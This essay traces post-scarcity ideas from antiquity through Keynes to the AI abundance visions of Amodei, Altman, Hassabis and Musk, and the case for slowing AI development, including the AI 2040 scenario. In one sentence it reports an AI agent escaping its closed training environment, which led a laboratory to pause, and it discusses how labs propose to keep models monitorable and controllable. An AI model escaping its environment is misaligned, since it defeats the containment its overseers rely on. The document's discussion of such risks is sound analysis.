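# Visions of a post-scarcity future and their role in motivating work on transformative AI

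## What post-scarcity means and where the idea came from

Post-scarcity is a condition in which the goods people need are so cheap to produce that everyone can have them. Writers have imagined versions of it since antiquity, and over the past sixty years a growing number have expected artificial intelligence to bring it about. Many people now building advanced AI have in mind a future in which machines make goods plentiful, income no longer depends on a job, and people follow their curiosity. Others accept this vision but would move toward it slowly, and critics regard it as a mistake, a distraction from the dangers of AI, or a cover for private interests.

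Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its ability, so it need not be superintelligent. Many copies of a system no cleverer than a good engineer might transform an economy. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or work requirement. It comes up in discussions of abundance because even cheap goods are little use to someone with no income, but a country could adopt it without advanced AI.

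The word "scarcity" has two meanings, and people who argue about post-scarcity often switch between them. In everyday speech, a good is scarce when people go without it. Economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, however much of it there is. Tap water in a rich city is scarce in the economic sense because households pay for it and could have spent the money on something else, yet hardly anyone there goes thirsty. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, defines post-scarcity in the usual way, as a state in which the goods that meet human needs are abundant and free to all, and expects prices above zero to persist whatever AI can do. A society could end scarcity in the everyday sense and still have prices, markets and things only one person can own, such as an original painting.

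### Older versions of the idea

The Chinese sociologist Sun Liping (2026), in *要警惕技术乌托邦主义* ("Beware of technological utopianism"), begins with the Greek poet Hesiod, who described a golden age when the earth bore crops untilled. Hesiod placed that age in the past and credited it to the gods. Aristotle introduced the idea of machines replacing labour, remarking in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave and plectrums play the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. He was defending slavery, arguing that households need living tools because shuttles do not move themselves. He did not mean the remark as a forecast, though later readers took it as a promise.

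In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More imagined a society that met everyone's needs without machines. People on the island work six hours a day and take what they need from public stores without paying. Six hours are enough because everybody works, including the kinds of gentlemen and retainers who were idle in More's Europe, and because wants are modest. The islanders wear plain clothes, hold no private property and use gold for chamber pots. They still rely on bondsmen for the dirty work, much as Aristotle's society relied on the slaves he called living tools.

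Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the most famous description of the life that would follow. In *The German Ideology*, written in 1845–46, they imagined that a person could hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticise after dinner, without ever becoming a hunter, fisherman, herdsman or critic. This would require society as a whole to regulate production. It would also require a great prior growth in productive power, without which, they warned, common ownership would only spread poverty.

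Oscar Wilde combined Aristotle's idea of machines replacing slaves with the socialist demand for common ownership. In "The Soul of Man under Socialism" (1891), he argued that civilisation requires slaves and that the slaves should be machines. They would work the mines, stoke the steamers and clean the streets while people made beautiful things or enjoyed their leisure. Wilde wanted everyone to own the machines so that everyone would gain from them. He observed that when one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, five hundred men lose their jobs and go hungry.

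The versions technologists know best come from science fiction. Korinek names *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as influences on Silicon Valley. In *Star Trek*, especially *The Next Generation* (1987), devices called replicators make meals and objects on request, and the citizens of a future Earth have given up money. The writers assumed that morals would change along with technology, since their characters work to improve themselves and humanity. Banks, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) onwards, described a galactic civilisation with no money and almost no laws, whose human citizens do much as they please. Superintelligent machines called Minds run it, and the humans could not overrule them, so the civilisation depends on the Minds staying benevolent.

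### Keynes's forecast and its record

The English economist John Maynard Keynes attached numbers and a date to the hope of a post-scarcity future. He first tried out the argument in 1928 on several small societies, including the Essay Society of Winchester College. He expanded it into a lecture in Madrid in June 1930 and published it that October, during the Great Depression, as *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* names the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the inventor Buckminster Fuller among others who made similar forecasts, but later writers use Keynes's as their benchmark.

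Keynes based his case on compound growth. He calculated that if the world's capital grew by 2 per cent a year, it would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, or roughly 1.4 to 2.1 per cent growth a year. He also concluded that humanity might solve its "economic problem" (the struggle for subsistence) within the century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population.

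Greater output would not free anyone from work if wants grew just as fast. Keynes answered this objection by dividing needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs might be insatiable, but argued that people could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps quite soon, and would then prefer to spend their energies on other things.

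The fifteen-hour week is a smaller part of the essay than its fame suggests. Keynes proposed it as a remedy for idleness and did not derive it from his growth figures. He thought most people would need some work to be content, so they should share whatever remained, and three hours a day would be enough. Idleness troubled him because evolution had fitted human beings for the struggle to subsist. He looked on the end of that struggle "with dread", expecting something like a general nervous breakdown. He called the rich of his day "our advance guard" and thought most of them had failed disastrously at living without necessary work. He hoped that with more experience people would do better, and would come to see the love of money as a morbid condition. But he wrote that avarice and usury must remain "our gods" for at least another hundred years, because only they could bring humanity out of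 economic necessity.

The growth forecast has held up well. Real output per person in the United States in 2022 was 7.3 times its 1930 level, according to the official accounts cited in Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*. *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, by the blogger Stella (2026), puts the multiple for 2024 at 7.8. Britain grew more slowly but reached a little over five times its 1931 level by 2011, according to *The 15-Hour Week*, by the economic historian Crafts (2021). Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, judges the rich countries on track to match or exceed the forecast by 2030. They grew this much despite a world war and while the world's population roughly quadrupled.

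Working hours have fallen far less than Keynes predicted. They had already been falling for decades when he wrote, so he was extending a trend. In 1870, people in most of the countries that industrialised early worked more than 3,000 hours a year, and Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) reports that the total has since roughly halved. Gilmore's *The working week in manufacturing since 1820* finds that the week was 60 to 90 hours in the nineteenth century and is around 40 today, with the decline stalling from the 1950s and 1960s. Keynes's fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year, whereas British men averaged 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, by Crafts's figures. Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) shows that the American week shrank from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970 and then stopped shrinking.

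Working hours kept falling in some countries. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour research institute, shows the Japanese average falling from 2,093 hours in 1985 to 1,617 in 2024, while the American average fell only from 1,882 to 1,796. These averages include part-timers, so growth in part-time work can lower them even if full-time hours stay the same.

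Friedman attributes the stall to the distribution of income. Keynes wrote about the average standard of living, but most people live on something nearer the median, and in the United States the gap between the two widened. Real median family income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year over the next four decades. The slowdown began at about the time the working week levelled off. Stella makes a related argument using newer data. An hour of work in American business now produces two and a half times what it did in 1973, so sixteen hours yield what forty once did. But an hour's pay for an ordinary worker buys only 19 per cent more (excluding housing from the prices), so a worker content with the 1973 standard of living would still need to work about 34 hours a week.

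The timing fits the American case well, but distribution cannot be the whole explanation. Extended at its 1947–2012 growth rate, Friedman's median still rises about three and a half times over a century, which would have paid for a good deal of leisure if people had been satisfied with their grandparents' way of life. Inequality also widened in nearly all rich countries, including some where hours kept falling. Friedman himself also cites habit and social pressure to consume. Crafts reviews other explanations economists have debated: new goods created new wants, advertising changed tastes, and households spent to keep up with one another, which is an example of Keynes's relative need. A higher wage also has opposing effects on hours, since it makes time off easier to afford but increases the income lost by taking it.

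Crafts's own contribution is to look for the missing leisure in retirement. A British man aged 20 could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. The hours he could expect over his lifetime for leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58 per cent. Keynes was too cautious on this measure, since his fifteen-hour week, combined with retirement at 65 and what experts of the 1930s believed about life expectancy, would have implied a rise of 53 per cent. Leisure alone rose by about 42 per cent, less than the 57 per cent his assumptions implied, because men took on more housework as married women entered paid employment. (Crafts admits that the 1931 figure for housework is an educated guess, but the shortfall remains under his higher and lower guesses.) Longer retirement also helps to explain why the working week stayed long. People who expect sixteen years without wages have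 to save for them, which discourages them from working less when they are younger.

Keynes's worry that people would lack purpose without work has not been properly tested, because people of working age have never had as much leisure as he predicted. Retirement is the closest comparison, and it makes the worry look misplaced. In British surveys from 2011 to 2015 that Crafts cites, life satisfaction averaged 7.85 out of 10 at age 70, higher than at any age between 20 and 65. But retired people have already had careers, and nobody thinks less of them for not working, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how a thirty-year-old would fare.

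Despite this, people still predict a shorter working week. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, and Bill Gates have both said that AI could bring a working week of two or three days. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) disputes this prediction.

### How AI became the expected means

Keynes relied on steady progress across the whole economy rather than on any particular invention. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed such an invention in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result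 an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People who quote this sentence often leave out the proviso.

Wilde's vision of abundance depended on a separate machine for every unpleasant job, and Keynes's depended on a century of separate improvements. Good's argument, though not about economics, made it possible to hope that a single invention would produce the rest.

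In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build products atom by atom, including copies of themselves, so that the cost of most goods would fall towards the cost of materials and energy. AI would do the design work, completing a great deal of engineering in a short time. Drexler gave as much attention to the dangers, from replicators escaping control to states using them for conquest or oppression. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential growth of computing to predict human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and a "singularity", a transformation of human life by machine intelligence, in 2045.

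People who took such ideas seriously found one another on e-mail lists. The Extropians list, which dates from the early 1990s, brought together enthusiasts for longer lives, greater intelligence and the settlement of space. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young contributor, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and soon afterwards started another list, SL4, short for "shock level four", his label for the most radical ideas about the future. In a 2024 essay on the possible benefits of AI, Rudolf and Florence trace the AI safety movement to SL4, whose members discussed and aimed for an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe. Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not care about human beings unless its makers worked out how to make it care, and his institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to that problem.

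Concern about the dangers of AI thus developed among people who had first been attracted by the prospect of abundance. Rudolf and Florence argue that people then talked less about the benefits as the technology drew nearer. Researchers who expected extinction concentrated on preventing it, policy specialists did not want to sound like science fiction, and recent progress drew attention to concrete problems in machine learning. New AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, took up the hope of abundance for a time and set out to build general AI so that it could solve other problems.

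## The case for building advanced AI for the sake of abundance

### From a hope to a company's purpose

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. He told Fortune that its mission was "solving intelligence" and then using it "to solve everything else". In an early talk covered by IBTimes UK, he compared the company to the Apollo programme. The reasoning is that if a shortage of intelligence holds back medicine, energy and other fields, then anyone who wants progress in all of them should work on intelligence first. Good had implied as much when he wrote of the "last invention".

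Hassabis looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions open new branches of research. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, discuss protein folding as the leading example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many for any computer to try. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over three or four decades, and could then predict a new structure within seconds. Over a year, DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science and put the results in a free database. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

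AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can remove an obstacle for thousands of researchers at once. It is weaker evidence that AI can solve "everything else", because DeepMind picks problems that suit its methods. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein folding has all three, but people disagree about the objective when a country divides up its income. For the wider mission, he looks to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

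According to Fortune, DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 spurred Elon Musk and the start-up investor Sam Altman to join forces. In December 2015 they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, promising to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make money for investors. OpenAI's founders thus added a claim about who should gain from AI to DeepMind's earlier account of what AI would do. OpenAI has since raised enormous sums from investors, but its stated mission is still to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In a June 2026 restatement, it also said that it did not want power to be concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals.

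### How much more intelligence could achieve

Neither founding promise came with an estimate of how much better life would become, or how fast. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had earlier worked in biology and neuroscience, published one in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He first defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use everything available to a person working at a computer. It carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, either separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

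He thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026 but did not argue for a date. His forecasts cover the five to ten years after powerful AI exists, whenever that is.

Amodei takes a position between two extreme views of what a country of geniuses could do. He rejects the view that it would transform the world within days, since people would still have to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejects the view that greater intelligence would add very little because data and social habits set the pace of progress. His reasoning draws on the economic concept of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input, which depends on what else is in short supply. For example, an air force with more pilots than planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

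He names five things that could run short:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a vastly better computer can see only slightly further ahead.
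- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow good ideas as well as bad ones. Amodei gives nuclear power as an example of a technology that works but has had much less effect than it could.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy.

Most of these limits loosen with time. An AI might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help to build a bigger accelerator. Amodei therefore expects other shortages to hold intelligence back severely at first and less so later, though physical laws never give way. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He thinks this will probably happen, but that it will matter less than many people imagine, because the limits outside the datacentre will still be there. (Economists dispute how tightly such bottlenecks would bind, a question for the section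 on whether AI could end scarcity.)

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in a decade

Amodei takes this reasoning furthest in biology. He argues that biologists should picture AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new methods of measurement, rather than as a tool. He is replying to the many biologists who doubt that AI can do much for them, because they think it can analyse data but cannot produce better data.

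His estimate depends on major discoveries, which are usually new techniques such as gene editing, genome sequencing or mRNA vaccines. He guesses that biologists make about one a year and that these drive more than half of all progress in the field. He believes that with many more talented researchers, the rate could be at least ten times higher. The same small group of people tends to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries began as poorly funded side projects, so money was not the main obstacle. Most do not depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once.

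Progress at ten times the usual rate for five to ten years would equal 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He doubts that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take several rounds. He is less worried about clinical trials, the usual objection to forecasts of rapid medical progress. He argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Drugs that work very well win approval faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID did in nine months.

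He expects nearly all natural infectious diseases to be prevented or treated, cancer to fall by 95 per cent or more, Alzheimer's disease to be prevented and most mental illness to be cured. He also thinks the human lifespan could double, to about 150 years.

All of this depends on the figure of ten, which is Amodei's guess. His evidence shows that talent matters in biology, but not that ten times the talent would yield ten times the discoveries. The easiest discoveries may come first, and in hindsight any discovery looks as if somebody could have made it sooner. His forecast about lifespan is even weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and doubling it again would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still bases his forecast on the trend.

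### Poverty, democracy and the reasons for silence

Medical progress on this scale might still not reach poor countries. Output per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and Amodei would consider it "a terrible moral failure" if AI made only rich countries richer. He thinks about half of the new health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which the developing world's economy grows by 20 per cent a year. Half of that growth would come from governments using AI to make better economic decisions, and half from the spread of new technology. For the first half, his precedent is the East Asian economies that grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. He estimates that in this scenario sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present output per head in five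 to ten years.

Only the ten-year end of that range is plausible at 20 per cent annual growth, which would turn $2,000 into about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. China's figure is now around $13,000. The region's population is also growing by roughly 2.5 per cent a year, so total output would have to grow faster than 20 per cent a year for output per person to grow at that rate. Amodei calls the scenario a goal to aim for and says that it will not happen by default.

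He says he is less sure about economics than about biology, because an economy is complex and has many human constraints, such as corruption and weak institutions. Within rich countries, he expects markets to lower the price of new treatments and voters to demand access to them, but he considers wealth inequality a harder problem. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He thinks a large universal basic income might then be a small part of the answer, but he does not claim to know the rest.

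He is even more doubtful about politics. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour democracy or peace in the way he expects it to favour health, and he notes that it will probably improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly, keep the necessary chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. It would then offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Under this plan, abundance is partly a reward for supporting the coalition, and rivalry with autocracies is a reason to hurry that has little to do with curing disease.

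Despite these large hopes, Amodei gives four reasons why he and Anthropic have talked much more about AI's dangers. First, market forces will deliver the technology and many of its benefits, whereas the risks depend on what people do, so effort spent on risks achieves more. Second, a company's praise for its own product sounds like propaganda. Third, he dislikes it when heads of AI companies talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the subject seem unreal to most people.

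Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thinks people need something to fight for. "Fear is one kind of motivator, but it's not enough," he writes, and adds that hope is needed too. He offers no evidence for this claim about motivation, which psychologists have studied and a later section examines. If markets will bring most of the benefits whatever Anthropic does, as the first of his four reasons holds, then the prospect of curing cancer is a poor reason for Anthropic in particular to build powerful AI. It is a better reason to prevent disasters that could stop anyone from enjoying the cure, and Amodei mostly uses it this way. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks of powerful AI, starts from the same definition of the technology.

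### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that shortages of ideas and of the energy to carry them out have long held humanity back. He expects both intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those two and good governance, he writes, people could in theory have anything else.

Altman describes two processes that would be self-reinforcing. In one, researchers use AI to speed up AI research, until they can do a decade's work in a year or even a month. In the other, people build the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means, and the robots then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to build more robots, chip plants and datacentres. As robots take over this work, the price of intelligence should fall towards the price of electricity. Altman reports that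 an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, about as much as an efficient light bulb uses in a couple of minutes.

Altman's phrase for the result, "intelligence too cheap to meter", echoes a failed prediction. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter, but households still pay for the electricity they use. Altman also made forecasts with dates, and one has already come true. He said 2026 would probably bring systems that can find novel insights, and in November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the confusion this caused among mathematicians. Altman's next forecast was that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

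To share the benefits of AI, Altman proposes that the industry first solve the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. It should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and trusts that a much richer world will be able to afford new policies. In 2021, he had proposed taxing capital. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI suggested a four-day week without a pay cut and a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens. The fund would give a stake to every citizen of the United States, but not to people in other countries.

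Hassabis expects "radical abundance" to come from advances in science. Xony's *Demis Hassabis on Google DeepMind*, an undated second-hand profile, reports his estimate that AGI is five to ten years away. His colleague Manyika told Reuters that a typical Hassabis response is "Why not make it available to everybody? Why not solve everything?" (profile carried by bdnews24, 2025). The free AlphaFold database is a precedent for this, though giving away scientific results is far cheaper than giving everyone an income.

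He is also stricter than the others about what would count as success. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that nobody had yet "cracked" the problem of getting AI to learn continuously. As one test, he suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not meet his standard, because he wants AI to come up with conjectures that good as well as prove them.

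Musk makes the largest promises with the least explanation. Since at least 2023, when he discussed AI with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, he has predicted an "age of abundance" in which machines produce so much that everyone could live well, with a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. Hilotin reports in *Elon Musk* that Musk has lately suggested money could matter less once machines make most things at very low cost. At an investment forum in November 2025, Musk guessed that work would become optional within ten to twenty years.

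Musk repeated the forecast at the White House on 29 September 2026, beside President Trump. He said that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present had, including himself. A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Musk answered that jobs had always changed, and recalled the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand.

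This reply didn't address the reporter's point about how someone without a job would pay for the care. Stanciuc's figures show that a country can have plenty of medicine and still leave people without it. Healthcare cost $14,775 per American in 2024, nearly double the figure for similarly rich countries, yet Americans die about 3.7 years younger, and about 26.7 million of them were uninsured for all of 2025. Musk could say that universal high income would solve the problem, but then the history of bank clerks is irrelevant, because the clerks found other jobs and lived on their wages.

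| | What he promises | When | How | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cures for most diseases, longer lives, fast growth in poor countries | 5–10 years after powerful AI arrives | Millions of AI researchers at or above expert level | Everyone, if companies and governments work at it |
| Altman | Abundant intelligence and energy, and through them almost anything | The 2030s | AI that speeds up AI research, and robots that build robots | Everyone, through cheap and wide access once AI is aligned |
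| Hassabis | "Radical abundance" through science | AGI in 5–10 years | AI that solves root-node problems | Everybody, with AlphaFold's free database as a precedent |
| Musk | Universal high income and excellent medical care | Work optional in 10–20 years | Superintelligence and humanoid robots | Everyone, because machines make so much |

Amodei's future differs from Altman and Musk's, and the evidence for them is uneven. Amodei sets aside robotics, manufacturing and energy, so his forecast could come true in full and leave people healthy but still short of housing. Altman and Musk promise material abundance, which would require cheap robots that can run whole supply chains, and nobody has built those yet. The evidence is strongest for an abundance of knowledge, because AI has already produced important results in biology and mathematics.

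Taken together, though, the four make a serious argument for building advanced AI. Solving nearly every problem people care about takes intelligence, AI could supply it in quantities no university system could match, and some of those problems kill millions of people a year. Anyone who accepts these premises must conclude that each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented, and advocates of a slower course have to answer that argument.

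### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

AI developers have begun to qualify the argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer. OpenAI cited his essay as one of its reasons for requesting shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Altman and Pachocki had also qualified the goal itself in June. Their statement, quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*, fits poorly with Musk's picture of machines doing nearly all the work.

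On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control. They gave this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They added that they would rather never build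 superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Altman and Brockman want the same rules for all laboratories so that a cautious one does not fall behind. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors when it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair comment on the text, which would not yet stop any laboratory, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when a laboratory has shown good safeguards could still stop it for years.

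Amodei published his own essay the same day, calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Amodei announced Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps are small but specific, and Anthropic can take them without anyone else's agreement.

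Altman has not given up the vision. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes a podcast released on 6 December in which he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and talked of nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. But in the same conversation Altman, who calls himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, would go well for people. He wants limits on how fast and how far it may go.

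In 2025 he had welcomed an early form of that process as the way to get ten years of research done in one, so limits on it would slow the route to abundance that he found most exciting. They would affect Amodei's forecast much less. His compressed century needs many AI systems that are somewhat better at research than the best human scientists, and it assumes that beyond some point experiments, data and institutions hold progress back more than a lack of intelligence does. If Amodei is right, laboratories could stop well short of the most powerful AI they could build and still deliver most of the medical advances he predicts.

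## The case for reaching the same abundance slowly

Some of the people who most want a post-scarcity future think AI laboratories should take longer to reach it. They accept that AI could cure diseases and make goods plentiful, and that people will die because of a delay. But a catastrophe could kill everyone and prevent that abundance, so they would wait if waiting made a catastrophe much less likely. How long to wait depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk and on whose lives count.

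### Hope as a reason for care

In "Letter from Utopia" (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), describes what is at stake by imagining a letter to a present-day human from the person they could become. This future self has a far longer life, a larger mind and joys that present-day language cannot describe, and urges the reader to work towards all three. But the future self has no blueprint or timetable to offer, and will exist only if people find the way themselves.

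Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who worked at the Oxford institute Bostrom directed, defined this hope in "Existential Risk and Existential Hope" (2015). They described an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys most of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. They called the opposite an existential "eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. Such an event leaves the future with much more expected value than it had before, and existential hope is the chance of one happening. These definitions imply that the better the future AI could bring, the more a catastrophe would destroy, so a person with Amodei's hopes has more reason for care than someone who expects only modest benefits from AI.

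Rudolf and Florence took a similar view in their 2024 essay, *Positive visions for AI*. They thought the shift from hopes to warnings was dangerous in itself. Warnings can attract people to the technology. Altman, for example, credited Yudkowsky with getting him interested in AI. Models also learn from what people write about AI, so they might pick up bad behaviour from stories about it. Rudolf and Florence wanted the wealth, energy and scientific progress that AI could bring, but they urged great caution about letting AI systems improve themselves, because nobody knew whether people could control the result.

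### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed attempt to combine this hope with caution. The AI Futures Project is a small American non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* introduces its scenario, *Plan A*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction" and as the least bad plan its six authors know of.

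*Plan A* is a year-by-year scenario. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) explains that the United States makes only good choices in it, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including by trying to cheat. (Scott Alexander, a blogger, wrote parts of the scenario but is not a named author.) When AI is close to automating its own development, an American president proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees. Governments then monitor the large datacentres and raise a shared limit on AI ability, holding it steady whenever safety research falls behind. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as good as the best human experts and spend several years using it to work on alignment and most other problems. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

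Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario grows very fast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo on the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that annual growth reaches about 85 per cent by 2032–33, after which countries agree to let the economy no more than double each year. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Kokotajlo describes people living in new apartment blocks built by robots and feeling "incredibly wealthy" because everything has become so cheap. He is much less sure about social life, but expects political factions to break up and new ideologies to replace old ones, with some of the new ones based on ideas that originated with AIs.

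People without wages live on a "citizen's dividend" paid for by AI. Alexander says it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. This 64-fold rise is far faster than economic growth because the payment follows the supply of computing power. The scenario's own text, as quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, lists $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Paying $1 million to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $270 trillion a year, about nine times what the country produced in 2025.

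Adults outside the United States and China, which has its own boom, receive far less, an average of $1,200 a year at first and about $10,000 by 2035. That would transform life in sub-Saharan Africa, but an American's dividend would still be a hundred times a foreigner's. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario, reports that the scenario's writers regard this gap as a concession to political reality and do not claim that it is fair.

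In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) found the economics unconvincing even if one accepts the technology. If he is right, the economic gains would be smaller or come later. The argument for caution would still hold, but the people asked to wait could expect less in return.

### A surplus large enough for rivals

Alexander thinks abundance makes caution politically possible. He had despaired of choosing between racing towards superintelligence and blocking progress, which he considers historically "one of the worst possible bets". *Plan A* persuaded him that people on both sides could get more than they ask for. An accelerationist who wants a cure for cancer by 2050 would get it by 2035, and one who wants the economy to grow by 10 per cent a year would see it grow by 100 per cent. Safety researchers would get their extra decade. He argues that if AI is as powerful as both sides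 believe, the surplus "can satisfy everyone".

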